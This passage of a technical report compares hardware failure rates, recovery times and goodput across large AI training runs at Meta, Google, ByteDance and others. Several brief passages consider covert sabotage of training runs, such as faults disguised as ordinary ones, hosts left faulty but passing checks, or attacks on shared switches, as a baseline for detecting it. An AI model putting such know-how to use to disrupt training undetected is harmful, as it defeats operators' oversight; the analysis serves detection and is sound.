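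Keeping spare GPUs idle helps because they need little power, so the other 64 can use more and run about 3.4% faster. The model predicts that the cluster produces about 2% more useful work as a result. Meta's choice therefore depends on power limits as well as reliability, and another operator might not need so many spares. ByteDance kept four spare hosts for a job on 1,024, a reserve of only 0.4%.

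Spares in the rack help when a few GPUs fail, but damage to an entire rack disables its spares too, and the job then needs a reserve rack. In the design with eight spares per rack, Quirk and colleagues set aside only 1.4% of racks as reserves, or about 14 of the 1,024.

Even if Meta met its target of 100,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, a job on a million GPUs would be interrupted every six minutes, so spares alone would not be enough. Meta therefore trains several data-parallel replicas, or full copies of the model, at once. When a fault hits one replica, the others repeat the current step and continue. Salpekar and colleagues tested such a system on 98,000 GPUs.

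### The large runs compared

The table puts Meta's figures in the same units and adds Beam for comparison. The minutes for Muse Wonder assume a job on 100,000 GPUs.

| Run and events counted | GPUs | GPU-hours per interruption | Effective time or goodput | Minutes lost per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, unexpected stops | 16,384 | 51,000 | over 90% | under 19 |
| Llama 3, all stops | 16,384 | 46,000 | over 90% | under 17 |
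| Meta's later job | about 32,000 | 83,000 | 95–97% | 5–8 |
| Muse Wonder pretraining | 100,000 (assumed) | 47,000 | over 85% | under about 4 |
| Prometheus after further fixes | varies | over 54,000 | not given | not given |
| Prometheus, from the daily rate | varies | 17,500 | not given | not given |
| Beam, all recoveries | 6,144 | 29,000 | about 83% | 47 |

Reliability per GPU-hour improved between Llama 3 and the 32,000-GPU job but fell on Prometheus, which has newer and more tightly connected hardware. A failure rate measured on an older cluster may therefore be too low for a new one. The time lost per stop is less certain, but all of Meta's figures are well below Beam's 47 minutes. Based on these averages, one more ordinary fault would have delayed any of Meta's runs by less than 20 minutes.

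However, averages are a weak guide to the worst stops, and Meta has not published a duration for each interruption in the Llama 3 run or the 32,000-GPU job. Wan and colleagues give more detail on ByteDance's jobs, separating the time spent detecting a fault, locating it and restarting. They also list manual restarts for code changes separately, whereas the 678 interruptions in Meta's later job include only unexpected ones.

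Effective training time also leaves out slowdowns, such as the 1–2% daily variation in Llama 3's speed that midday heat caused.

The companies' reasons for publishing may affect which figures they report. Lee and colleagues were presenting Meta's new cluster to the public, so they had reason to emphasise its successes. Salpekar and colleagues were proposing a replacement for synchronous training, so a high estimate of the losses from synchronous training at 100,000 GPUs supported their proposal. Their figure of 95–97% for the smaller job is easier to trust because it favours the method they wanted to replace.

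Neither of Meta's lists of causes has a category for deliberate interference. If covert sabotage had stopped one of these runs, Meta would probably have recorded the stop as an ordinary fault. The most likely categories are communication timeouts and unknown causes, which together account for 7 of the 419 unexpected stops in the Llama 3 run and 68 of the 678 in the later job.

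## Google's reports on TPU training

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, which it designs itself and connects differently from the GPUs in Meta's clusters. Its reports describe how a run recovers from a fault and give the percentage of time spent on useful work, but they rarely give the number of times a run stopped. Readers can estimate some of the missing numbers from the published ones.

### Blocks of 64 chips joined by mirrors

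*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes the TPU v4 pod, a group of 4,096 chips that Google has used since 2020. Each host has four chips, and 16 hosts fill a rack. Google calls the 64 chips in a rack a cube because they form a 4 × 4 × 4 grid. Each cube has 96 optical links to 48 optical circuit switches, which use tiny mirrors to direct light from one fibre to another. Google can join any cubes in the pod into one network by turning the mirrors, even if the cubes are not adjacent.

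The previous pods had fixed wiring, so a job needed a block of neighbouring chips that were all healthy, and one broken host could make a large area unusable. Zu and colleagues estimate that, for a job on 1,024 hosts, each host had to be available 99.9% of the time with fixed wiring, but only 99% with the switches. The switches and fibre make up less than 5% of a pod's capital cost.

Much of this flexibility is new to TPUs, but typical GPU clusters already had it. An ordinary network connects all their hosts, so a replacement host doesn't have to be next to the others. The TPU design also loses more hardware per fault, because one broken host takes its whole cube of 64 chips out of a large job.

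### From the fault to a rewired pod

Zu and colleagues describe what happens when a host fails during training:

1. A monitoring program on the host detects the fault and notifies Borg, Google's cluster scheduler.
2. Borg notifies the job, which saves a checkpoint if it still can. Borg then removes the job and marks the host as unavailable.
3. Borg proposes a new set of cubes. Another program, Pod Manager, gives each cube a position in the grid and works out which cubes must connect.
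4. Pod Manager tells the switches to make the connections that do not already exist. If it finds that one is impossible, it rejects the proposal and Borg chooses other cubes.
5. Borg sends the job to the new hosts, where a preflight check runs a small sample workload and tests the links.
6. The networking software maps the connections and sets the routes for data. The job then loads its latest checkpoint and continues.

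The mirrors move in milliseconds. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first models of that name, reports that rearranging the cubes takes about 10 seconds. Rewiring is therefore a small part of the stop. The job still loses time to detecting the failure, starting up again and redoing lost work, as it would on GPUs.

A broken switch causes a different problem because every cube in the pod connects to it. The software can send data around the missing links, but the longer routes slow the job down. Zu and colleagues found that losing one switch slowed a language model by 2.6% and recommendation models by 0.5% to 8.6%. Damage to several switches at once could have a much larger effect. Routes stay fixed while a job runs, so a running job has to restart before it can use new ones.

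### About one hardware fault a day in each pod

On an average day, 0.08% of the hosts, 0.005% of the cables between chips and 0.04% of the optical switches fail. A pod has 1,024 hosts, 6,144 optical links and 48 switches. If the cable percentage applies to the optical links, the daily total is:

0.82 hosts + 0.31 links + 0.02 switches = about 1.15 faults

That is one fault per 86,000 chip-hours. Llama 3 had one stop from hardware or network causes per 58,000 GPU-hours, so TPU v4 equipment failed about a third less often per chip. But Nvidia rates the peak speed of the H100 GPUs used for Llama 3 at about 990 trillion operations per second, compared with 275 trillion for a TPU v4. For the same amount of peak computing, the TPU pod had about two and a half times as many faults.

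Zu and colleagues also report system availability of 99.98% and hardware outages in about 1% of training jobs, but neither figure describes a large run. The 99.98% probably measures whether the pod can still supply working cubes to the jobs that request them, because more than 0.02% of hosts are out of service at any time if repairing a host takes more than six hours. The 1% covers thousands of jobs a day, many of them small. A job that filled a pod for 30 days would encounter about 34 faults, at 1.15 a day.

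### Spare cubes in newer pods

A pod of Ironwood, the 2025 TPU generation, has 9,216 chips in 144 cubes. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pod can run four jobs of 2,048 chips and still have 16 spare cubes. These make up 11% of the pod, the same share that Meta keeps idle on Prometheus. A spare cube can replace any other cube in the pod, while Meta's spares can be used only within their own rack. Jouppi and colleagues add that Google can change the number of spares as it learns how reliable the parts are.

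*Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* (Vasudev and Pichika, 2026) estimates that at least 130 of the 144 cubes are fully working for 95% of a month, and at least 125 for 99% of it. A cube with one broken chip or link does not count as fully working, although smaller jobs can use the rest of it.

Their model treats each cube as failing independently, so the 95% figure implies that about nine cubes are out of order at a typical moment and that 127 or 128 are working at the 99% level. Google gives a slightly lower figure of 125, perhaps because it added a safety margin or allowed for faults that affect several cubes together. The rate of interruptions can't be calculated from the model, because nine cubes could be out of order through many short repairs or a few long ones.

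### Gemini 1.0: recovery from another copy in memory

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, on TPU v4 pods in several data centers. It kept more than one copy of the model's state in the machines' memory. When hardware failed, the software restored the state from an intact copy instead of loading a checkpoint from storage. This saved loading time and probably avoided most of the repeated training, since a copy in memory can be much more recent than the last checkpoint. Google also kept a few cubes in each pod as hot spares.

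*Gemini* reports that goodput for Google's largest training job rose from 85% to 97%. Goodput is the share of elapsed time spent on useful new steps, excluding rework, so the lost time fell from 3.6 hours a day to 43 minutes. Google attributes the increase to the faster recovery but does not identify the job that achieved 85%. That job may have trained an earlier model such as PaLM 2, in which case other changes could also have contributed.

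Google does not give the number of pods or stops, but the fault rate for TPU v4 allows a rough estimate of the time lost per fault. Two pods, the fewest consistent with Google's description, would have had 2.3 hardware faults a day. If these caused all the lost time, each accounted for about 19 minutes of it. With eight pods, the average would be just under 5 minutes. This range is similar to the estimates for Llama 3 and Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs.

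Recovery from memory works only if at least one complete copy survives. A power failure that hit every copy at once would send the run back to a stored checkpoint. Some hardware faults corrupt results without stopping the machines, and Google expected such faults to affect training every week or two.

### Gemini 2.5: training on fewer chips after a fault

Google trained the Gemini 2.5 models on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, again in more than one data center. When a fault hit one group of chips, called a slice, the software removed that slice and the others continued, so the whole run no longer had to wait for replacement hardware. *Gemini 2.5* reports that this delayed training by tens of seconds, whereas waiting for healthy machines used to take 10 minutes or more. Meta's system of replicas works on the same principle.

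Until the slice returns, the run continues at about 97% of its normal speed. If the slice is out for an hour, the run loses the equivalent of nearly two more minutes of training.

Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. The TPUs spent 6.6% of the time not computing, which Google attributes about equally to reconfigurations after these failures and to rare cases in which the method failed. Reconfigurations therefore took about 48 minutes a day. If each lasted 20 to 60 seconds, there were 48 to 143 a day, or two to six an hour, which fits Google's description. If each interruption had lasted 10 minutes, two an hour would have taken a third of the run's time, and six would have left almost no time for training.

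The rare failures also took about 48 minutes a day on average, so each must have lasted far longer than a normal reconfiguration. If there were two a week, for example, each would have lasted nearly three hours. These rare failures, like the three Llama 3 stops that needed manual work, are probably a better baseline than the routine ones for judging sabotage that disabled many slices at once.

Gemini 2.5's training run spent 93% of the time computing. Jouppi and colleagues call this figure "goodput" and describe the 97% for Gemini 1.0 as a similar measure. Excluding repeated steps lowers the Gemini 2.5 figure to about 89%, and much of the gap between 89% and 97% comes from debugging the model, not from hardware faults.

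### Larger runs and newer chips

Even a pause of tens of seconds wastes a lot of training time if it happens often enough. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates this problem and tests an alternative in which the chips are divided into groups, called learners. The learners train separately and exchange updates through a central program, so a fault pauses only one of them.

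| Simulated goodput | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run waits for repairs | 72% | 27% |
| The run continues on fewer slices, as in Gemini 2.5 | 88% | 58% |
| Eight separate learners | 98% | 88% |

The simulation assumes one interruption per chip per year, or one every 8,760 chip-hours. This is almost six times the rate for Llama 3, so the column for 150,000 chips is closer to a cluster of about 870,000 chips interrupted at Llama 3's rate. But the first row is probably too optimistic, because 72% goodput with a fault every 3.5 minutes implies that each stop lasts only about 80 seconds. If each stop lasted 10 minutes, goodput would be about 26%.

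Google simulated the failures but trained real models to check whether using separate learners made the models worse. They performed about as well as models from ordinary training, but the largest had only 9 billion parameters.

Google is aiming for goodput above 97% on TPU 8t, its newest training chip. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the system can route data around a faulty link without interrupting the job. The same fault would force a restart on TPU v4. A failed chip may still force the job to repeat some work. ServeTheHome, a technology site that covered Google's 2026 talk on TPU 8t, reports that the system brings in a spare and restores the job from a checkpoint.

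The 97% figure is a design target, and no measured result from a Gemini 3 or Gemini 4 run accompanies it. In June 2026, Jouppi and colleagues still used Gemini 2.5 as their most recent example.

### What can be compared with GPU runs

| Quantity | TPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours per hardware fault | 86,000 (TPU v4 pods) | 58,000 (Llama 3) |
| Share of time on new progress | 97% (Gemini 1.0), about 89% (Gemini 2.5) | over 90% (Llama 3), about 83% (Beam) |
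| Average time lost per interruption | about 40 seconds to 2 minutes (Gemini 2.5) | 5–8 minutes (Meta's 32,000-GPU job) |
| Number of stops in a run | not given | 466 in 54 days (Llama 3) |
| Causes of the stops | not given | listed for two Meta jobs |

The fault rates in the first row are only roughly comparable because Zu and colleagues count broken equipment across many pods, whether or not it stopped a job, while Meta counts interruptions to one run.

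The shares of time in the second row are more comparable, although for Llama 3, Meta may have counted some repeated steps as useful time.

The third row averages all the time Gemini 2.5 lost, including to the rare long failures, over the estimated 48 to 143 interruptions a day. It leaves out time spent repeating steps and the slowdown while a slice was missing. Even allowing for those, an ordinary hardware fault probably delayed Gemini 2.5 less than one delayed Meta's job.

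Google does not say how many pods it used to train Gemini 2.5, so the failure rate per chip is unknown. At the TPU v4 fault rate, two interruptions an hour would require about 170,000 chips, or 19 pods. If the run was smaller, either the newer chips failed more often or Google counted more kinds of events.

Google's other papers do not give absolute figures for interruptions either. Wongpanich and colleagues report that jobs of every size had all their chips available more than 95% of the time, but they show the effect of interruptions only as relative trends. Prabhudev and Ketkar list mean time between interruptions as a main measure for Google Cloud's GPU clusters but give no values.

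All of these figures come from Google, which sells access to TPUs and has a reason to present the hardware as reliable. The estimate of time lost per interruption is more credible than a design target because it includes the cases where Google's recovery method failed.

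## Statistics from whole clusters and thousands of jobs

Most of the figures so far come from runs that produced a published model, and each company decided which stops to count. Records from a whole cluster cover every job that ran on it over several months, including small tests and failed jobs, and the same rules apply to all of them. But the records contain less detail about each job, and engineers don't investigate most failures, so software has to infer the cause.

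### Meta's research clusters

Kokolis and colleagues studied two Meta research clusters, one with about 16,000 A100 GPUs and the other with about 8,000. Over 11 months, the clusters ran 4 million jobs, which used more than 150 million GPU-hours. The data end in 2024 and cover an older generation of GPU than the one used to train Llama 3.

More than 90% of the jobs needed less than one host, and together they used less than 10% of the GPU time. On the larger cluster, 60% of jobs completed and 24% ended with an error. Hardware failures affected 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the running time, because large jobs are the most likely to fail. The 18.7% includes all the time those jobs ran, not just the time they lost. A job that ran for six days before a host failed counts in full, even if it repeated only half an hour of work.

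Meta's software checks each host every 5 minutes for problems such as GPU errors, broken network links and missing storage connections. When a job fails, Meta attributes the failure to any serious problem the checks found in the job's last 10 minutes or in the 5 minutes after it ended. If a host stops responding, the scheduler records a host failure, sometimes with no further explanation. False alarms are uncommon, since fewer than 1% of the jobs that finished successfully had a failed check.

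This method can still attribute a failure to the wrong component. A communication timeout shows only that one GPU waited too long for the others. The GPU that reports it may be healthy, and the cause may be a host that got stuck loading data. The number of recorded failures also depends on what Meta checks for. When engineers add a new check, the failure rate appears to rise because the check finds faults that were already happening. A sudden rise in recorded failures is therefore weak evidence of sabotage unless the monitoring stayed the same.

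Cluster records also show how one job's failure can disrupt others. When a large job fails, Meta's scheduler restarts it at high priority and may interrupt smaller jobs to free up machines. One 1,024-GPU job restarted 35 times, interrupting other jobs 548 times. Kokolis and colleagues estimate that such interruptions accounted for 16% of the work lost to hardware failures. A company that reserves a cluster for a single run avoids this loss.

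### Measured and projected times to failure

Kokolis and colleagues give the mean time to failure for jobs of several sizes. The last column shows that time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| GPUs in the job | Mean time to failure | Basis | GPU-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47.7 days | measured | 9,200 |
| 1,024 | 7.9 hours | measured | 8,100 |
| about 4,000 | around 10 hours | measured, approximate | about 40,000 |
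| 16,384 | 1.8 hours | projected | 29,500 |
| 131,072 | 14 minutes | projected | 30,000 |

If every GPU failed at the same rate, the last column would be the same in every row. The projections use the larger cluster's rate for jobs on more than 128 GPUs, which was 6.5 failures per 1,000 hosts per day:

192,000 GPU-hours ÷ 6.5 failures = about 29,500 GPU-hours per failure

At that rate, a 1,024-GPU job would run for 29 hours between failures, not 7.9. The job that restarted 35 times is unlikely to explain the gap, because it could only if all the 1,024-GPU jobs together had used about 400,000 GPU-hours, or 0.3% of the total.

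Kokolis and colleagues do not explain the difference. They write that the measured times closely match the projection for jobs on 4 to 512 hosts, which includes jobs on 1,024 GPUs. The 7.9 hours may have been reported for the wrong job size, because it is close to the 7 hours projected for a job of about 4,000 GPUs. For large runs, the rate behind the projections is safer to use because it is calculated from all the jobs above 128 GPUs.

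The 14-minute figure for 131,072 GPUs is still probably too pessimistic for a well-run cluster. Meta's smaller cluster has the same design but had only 2.34 failures per 1,000 hosts per day, or one per 82,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 131,072 GPUs would run for 38 minutes between failures. Meta also replaced GPUs about three times as often on the larger cluster, and Kokolis and colleagues suspect that its jobs put more strain on them.

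Llama 3 provides a check at 16,384 GPUs. The two clusters' rates predict a failure every 1.8 or 5.0 hours at that size, and Meta measured 3.1 hours between unexpected stops. (Kokolis and colleagues also use their failure rates in a formula that predicts effective training time.)

### Hosts that fail repeatedly

Some hosts on the Meta clusters, which Kokolis and colleagues call lemon nodes, passed the regular checks but kept causing jobs to fail. To find them, Meta looked at 28 days of history for each host, including repair tickets, the different GPU errors it had, the times it went out of service and the jobs it had brought down. Researchers had kept their own lists of hosts to avoid, but these did not correlate strongly with failures.

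Meta identified 40 such hosts, 24 on the larger cluster and 16 on the smaller. The 24 made up 1.2% of the larger cluster but affected 13% of its daily jobs. The most common causes were faulty GPUs (28%), system memory (21%) and PCIe connections (15%).

A small number of bad hosts can do this much damage because large jobs use so many hosts. If 1.2% of hosts are bad and the scheduler picks hosts at random, a job on 64 hosts has a 54% chance of getting at least one:

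1 − 0.988⁶⁴ = 0.54

For a job on 128 hosts, the chance is 79%.

After Meta began detecting and removing these hosts, the share of jobs on 512 or more GPUs that failed fell from 14% to 4%. Some of this drop may have had other causes, since the clusters' failure rates also changed for unrelated reasons during the study. By these figures, the share of jobs that avoided failure rose from 86% to 96%, an improvement of about 12%. The paper also claims that large-job completion improved by more than 30%, which does not follow from these figures.

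Sabotage that left a host faulty but able to pass its tests could have the same effect, and finding the host from its history could take weeks.

### ByteDance: 55,000 incidents in three months

Wan and colleagues published a larger but less detailed record of 778,135 language-model training jobs at ByteDance over three months. They divide the incidents into explicit failures, which produce a clear error message or exit code; implicit failures, which do not; and manual restarts.

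| Incident | Type | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error from CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming software | explicit | 19,968 | 36.1% |
| Processor overload | explicit | 6,095 | 11.0% |
| Host out of memory | explicit | 5,567 | 10.1% |
| Not enough disk space | explicit | 2,755 | 5.0% |
| InfiniBand network error | explicit | 1,599 | 2.9% |
| Failed connection to a file system | explicit | 1,176 | 2.1% |
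| Error in HDFS, a shared storage system | explicit | 1,104 | 2.0% |
| Software container error | explicit | 781 | 1.4% |
| Operating-system crash | explicit | 203 | 0.4% |
| GPU memory error | explicit | 188 | 0.3% |
| External service error | explicit | 128 | 0.2% |
| GPU unavailable | explicit | 76 | 0.1% |
| Disk fault | explicit | 47 | 0.1% |
| Job hang | implicit | 5,506 | 9.9% |
| Drop in training speed | implicit | 442 | 0.8% |
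| Invalid number in the results | implicit | 148 | 0.3% |
| Change to code or data | manual restart | 9,582 | 17.3% |
| **All incidents** | | **55,365** | **100%** |

Explicit failures add up to 39,687, or 72% of the total, and implicit failures to 6,096, or 11%. The paper's introduction gives 38,236 and 5,948. Counting invalid numbers as explicit and leaving out InfiniBand errors produces exactly the introduction's figures, so the two sets of totals probably come from classifying the same incidents differently.

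ByteDance does not give the number of GPU-hours, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the table. The table is also less informative about hardware than Meta's lists. Overloaded processors, full memory and full disks make up 26% of the incidents, often because a job needed more than the host could supply. CUDA errors can come from a broken GPU or a mistake in the code.

Wan and colleagues traced one month's cases of three ambiguous symptoms to their causes in ByteDance jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Infrastructure caused 21 of 26 hangs, while users' code caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses. With four cases of invalid numbers included, infrastructure caused 45 of the 92 incidents, or about half. Meta, by contrast, attributed 78% of Llama 3's unexpected stops to hardware. The two figures cover different symptoms and jobs, and ByteDance's engineers were also changing their code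 throughout training, which gave software more chances to fail.

Explicit failures typically take 3 to 16 minutes to detect and diagnose, while a hang can take hours. Manual restarts need no detection or diagnosis. All three types of interruption require restarting the job, which often took more than 10 minutes on about 10,000 GPUs. ByteDance built ByteRobust to shorten these stages. Its monitors detect common hardware and network faults in 2 to 60 seconds. After it has located the fault, recovery from a CUDA error takes 93 seconds on average and at most 10 minutes. Invalid numbers take much longer to resolve, 71 minutes on average and at most two hours.

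Wan and colleagues also describe two long runs on 9,600 GPUs. The first, which reached the 97% effective training time, lasted three months and had 175 recorded incidents, including 20 manual restarts. If three months means 90 days, the 155 unplanned incidents occurred on average every 14 hours, or every 134,000 GPU-hours. At 97%, the run lost about 65 hours, an average of 22 minutes for each of the 175 incidents.

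Both estimates have weaknesses. The 97% is a peak, so the total loss was probably larger. The incident list seems incomplete because it has no category for faults that disappeared after a simple restart. Such restarts resolved 23% of failures across 19 of ByteDance's large jobs.

The second run lasted one month and trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. It had 125 incidents, including 31 manual restarts, so unplanned incidents came about every 8 hours. That is nearly twice as often as in the first run, which used the same number of GPUs. Wan and colleagues say that mixture-of-experts training needed many custom optimizations, which caused more code rollbacks and manual restarts. A failure rate measured on one model can therefore be wrong for the next, even on the same hardware.

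### Two smaller systems

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 63 hosts. The Korean company Upstage used 60 of the hosts to train Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, and Lablup supplied the job-management software. In 1,294 hours of training, 23 runs ended abnormally. That is one every 56 hours, or one per 27,000 GPU-hours, which is close to the rate on Meta's larger research cluster, although operators ended some of the 23 runs themselves.

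Each abnormal end caused an average of 0.98 hours of rework, because the software saved a checkpoint only about every 2.2 hours for most of the run. Loading the checkpoint and data after a restart took a median of 31 minutes. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when automatic retries restored the run and 3.3 hours when people did. The difference is uncertain because only four recoveries were automatic. The longest manual recovery took 53 hours, and Lablup attributes the long delays to failures at night and on weekends.

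A typical stop therefore delayed the run by three to four hours, including rework, compared with less than 20 minutes on Meta's large runs. Stops were rare, so these delays took up only about 5–7% of the time, although the medians understate the effect of the longest outages. The delay from one extra fault depends heavily on how well the operator has automated recovery. Large operators have the most reason to automate it because their runs stop so often.

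Automatic retries also have limits. One job failed 30 times in a row because restarting did not fix the underlying problem. In another case, replaced hardware could not rejoin the cluster until someone renewed its software licences. The job needed all 60 hosts, so it could not start until that hardware rejoined.

Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes up to 2,144 accelerators of a new, unnamed type. At first, more than 1,600 of them had 5.52 disruptions a day in total, or about one per 7,000 accelerator-hours. Large jobs ran for a median of 2.67 hours before failing.

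Microsoft then began testing hosts before assigning them to jobs and automated most of the recovery. Between March and July 2025, the average recovery time across all jobs fell from 2.52 hours to about 10 minutes. The longest time a large job ran without failing rose from 24 to 80 hours, but that is a weak measure of reliability because one lucky job can set the record.

| Cluster or run | Events counted | Accelerator-hours per event |
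|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, three-month run | recorded unplanned incidents | 134,000 |
| Meta, smaller research cluster | host and hardware failures | 82,000 |
| ByteDance, one-month run | recorded unplanned incidents | 74,000 |
| Meta, larger research cluster | host and hardware failures | 29,500 |
| Lablup | abnormal ends of runs | 27,000 |
| Microsoft, at first | disruptions across the cluster | 7,000 |

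Different definitions explain part of this almost twentyfold range, but the lowest figure comes from the least mature hardware. Llama 3 averaged one unexpected stop per 51,000 GPU-hours, which is near the middle of the range.

### Whether failures are independent

Many reliability estimates assume that hosts fail independently and at a constant rate. Wan and colleagues write that failures in large-scale training are typically independent and that several hosts rarely fail at once. They use this assumption to decide how many spare hosts to keep: two for a job on 128 or 256 hosts, three for 512 and four for 1,024. Those numbers imply that about 0.12% of hosts fail per day. In the three-month run, ByteDance replaced hosts after 128 explicit failures among 1,200 hosts, which gives the same rate. This supports the average but not the assumption of independence, since failures that came in bursts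 could produce the same average.

In Meta's data, the failure rate varies much more over time than chance would explain. On the larger research cluster, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 hosts per day. (The paper prints these as failures per host, which would mean that every host failed several times a day.) With 2,000 hosts and the overall rate of 6.5, an average month would have about 390 failures, and chance alone would rarely change that by more than 10%. The observed range is equivalent to 150 to 1,050 failures a month.

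Software and firmware bugs cause some of these waves. In late 2023, a GPU driver bug was the main cause of job failures on Meta's larger cluster until engineers fixed it. The firmware bug that Salpekar and colleagues found in Meta's solid-state drives is another example. Every host with the same faulty version is at risk, so failures can rise across the cluster without any new physical damage.

Failures also cluster by host, and not only at Meta. Of the ten GPU failures for which Lablup identified the host and time, three were on one host and two on another. If the ten had been spread randomly across the 63 hosts, the chance that at least one host would have three or more would have been about 3%. Three hosts also accounted for more than half of the exclusions from training jobs, but this is weaker evidence because operators often excluded hosts as a precaution.

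A count of error messages can greatly overstate the number of broken parts. In an extreme case, on the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois, one GPU produced 99% of the 38,905 memory errors that the hardware failed to contain, according to *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025). One such error persisted for 17 days during testing because nobody was monitoring for it.

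Failures are common early in the life of a job or a cluster, too. Many of Microsoft's jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before training started, which suggests that some hosts were already defective. On Delta, most of the serious memory errors occurred during the testing phase.

The evidence that failures increase again as hardware gets older is weaker. Wan and colleagues report more failures late in their two runs and attribute them partly to long use, but the engineers had also just introduced new code. On Titan, an older supercomputer, the earlier batch of GPUs had many more recorded failures than the later one, according to *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025). The difference could come from manufacturing as well as age. *SSH-Net* (2026), another analysis of Titan, counts only each GPU's first failure because one failure can trigger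 later ones.

Some faults give warning signs, but operators cannot yet rely on them. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026), which uses ByteDance data, finds that some types of fault give more warning than others. Lablup compared 751 measurements from its hosts and found none that consistently identified failing GPUs. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of cluster failures, therefore includes both random failures and repeated failures of particular servers that operators cannot identify in advance.

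Assuming that failures are independent works reasonably well for estimating how often a large job stops on average. A job on hundreds of hosts combines many mostly unrelated faults, which helps explain why Meta's inverse relationship between job size and time to failure held despite the bad hosts. The assumption works less well for predicting failures in a particular month or recognising sabotage, because several failures on one host, or a sudden increase after a software update, can easily have an ordinary cause.

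It is least reliable for equipment that many hosts share. Of Delta's eight system-wide outages, three came from the network, two from storage and none from a GPU. ByteDance treats a network switch failure as a separate case in its recovery tests and assumes that it disables 32 hosts at once. ByteDance keeps four spares for a 1,024-host job, so the job would have to wait for 28 more machines. Sabotage aimed at a shared switch would have the same effect.

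## Timed restarts and injected faults: what one interruption costs

Records from training runs and clusters show how much time operators lose in total, but rarely how long each part of a recovery takes. Engineers can measure each part directly by stopping or breaking a job on purpose and timing the recovery. They then know exactly when the fault began and which machine had it. Such tests are expensive on large clusters, so many of the results come from a single trial or from fewer than a few hundred GPUs.

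### Restarting 98,000 GPUs

Meta ran the largest published tests, in which Salpekar and colleagues timed restarts of synchronous jobs at several sizes, up to about 98,000 GPUs, and measured each stage separately.

The job first needs replacement machines. In the simplest version, it returns all its GPUs to Meta's internal cloud and requests a complete new set, which can take up to five minutes. If Meta keeps a few hot spares, the job replaces only the failed GPUs, and this stage is much shorter.

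The GPUs then reconnect, which took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, nearly twelve times as long for about six times as many GPUs. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's communication software, explains why. In Nvidia's standard library, NCCL, every GPU has to contact the same coordinating GPU in turn, so with 100,000 GPUs the last one waits 100 seconds to connect. The work of mapping the network also grows with the square of the number of GPUs, and beyond about 64,000 GPUs the queue of connection requests overflows.

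Si and colleagues report that the standard library took more than four minutes to set up 96,000 GPUs and that Meta's version was up to 11 times faster. At that speed, setup would take less than half a minute, but the 200 seconds in the restart tests also come from a customised Meta library. The elevenfold gain applies to creating one group that includes every GPU, and a job needs about ten groups, which may explain much of the difference. Better software can make reconnecting far quicker at smaller sizes. *MegaScale* (2024) reports that ByteDance's engineers cut the time from 1,047 seconds to under 5 on 2,048 GPUs, and to under 30 on more than 10,000.

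Next, the job starts PyTorch, checks the machines and loads the checkpoint. These steps took hardly any longer for larger jobs. The last delay is the first training step, which takes several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.

The restart took up to 10 minutes on the largest job. Reconnecting and the first step took about 200 seconds each, or two-thirds of that time. Adding five minutes to find machines would push the total past 10 minutes, so the figure almost certainly applies only when spares are ready. Salpekar and colleagues could not repeat the tests enough to average out chance variation.

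If training on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes, as they expect, a 10-minute restart each time leaves the 44% effective training time mentioned earlier, without counting detection or rework. Quirk and colleagues model Meta's clusters with one minute for detection and saves frequent enough to keep average rework to about two minutes. Adding both to the 10-minute restart leaves less than 5 minutes of progress in every 18, or 27%. They also assume a shorter restart of six minutes, so one interruption in their model takes about nine minutes in total.

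### Recovery one replica at a time

Meta's alternative, which Salpekar and colleagues call fault-tolerant HSDP (hybrid-sharded data parallelism), restarts only part of the job. The job trains several copies of the model, called data-parallel replicas, each spread over thousands of GPUs. At every step, each replica processes its own share of the data and calculates a gradient, a list of the changes to the model's weights that would reduce its errors. The replicas add their gradients together and all apply the same update, so they stay identical.

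When a GPU fails, recovery works as follows:

1. The other replicas wait for the gradient from the replica with the failed GPU. After 60 seconds, they give up on it.
2. In each surviving replica, a lead GPU asks the others whether they finished exchanging gradients. If they all did, the replica applies the update. Otherwise it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
3. The survivors reconnect with one another and continue training. If there were 12 replicas, the job loses a twelfth of its output.
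4. Meanwhile, the failed replica gets a replacement GPU, reconnects its own GPUs and does as much of its start-up work as it can.
5. When it is ready, it copies the current model from a healthy replica's machines while the others train the next step. The copying usually takes less time than the step.
6. The returning replica has not trained on any data in that step, so it sends a gradient of zeros. This leaves the total unchanged. It receives the same total as the others, applies the same update and ends up with the same model.
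7. From the following step, it trains normally.

The zeros let the returning replica catch up without making the others wait. Surviving replicas that had to repeat a step can also fall behind, and they catch up in the same way. In many other replicated computer systems, the healthy copies move ahead while a returning one loads, so they have to slow down or stop for it.

Salpekar and colleagues tested the method on about 98,000 H100 GPUs in four buildings, divided into 12 replicas of 8,192. An earlier simulation of a job this size on CPUs showed that the replicas would need 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy, and the engineers reduced this to 0.7 seconds. With no failures, the real job ran as fast as ordinary synchronous training.

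When the engineers killed one replica, the whole job stalled for about three minutes. This included the 60-second wait, 45 seconds from software that prevents sudden changes in power demand when many GPUs stop together, and 45 seconds from a bug. When the replica returned, it delayed the others by another 100 seconds, partly because its first step was slow.

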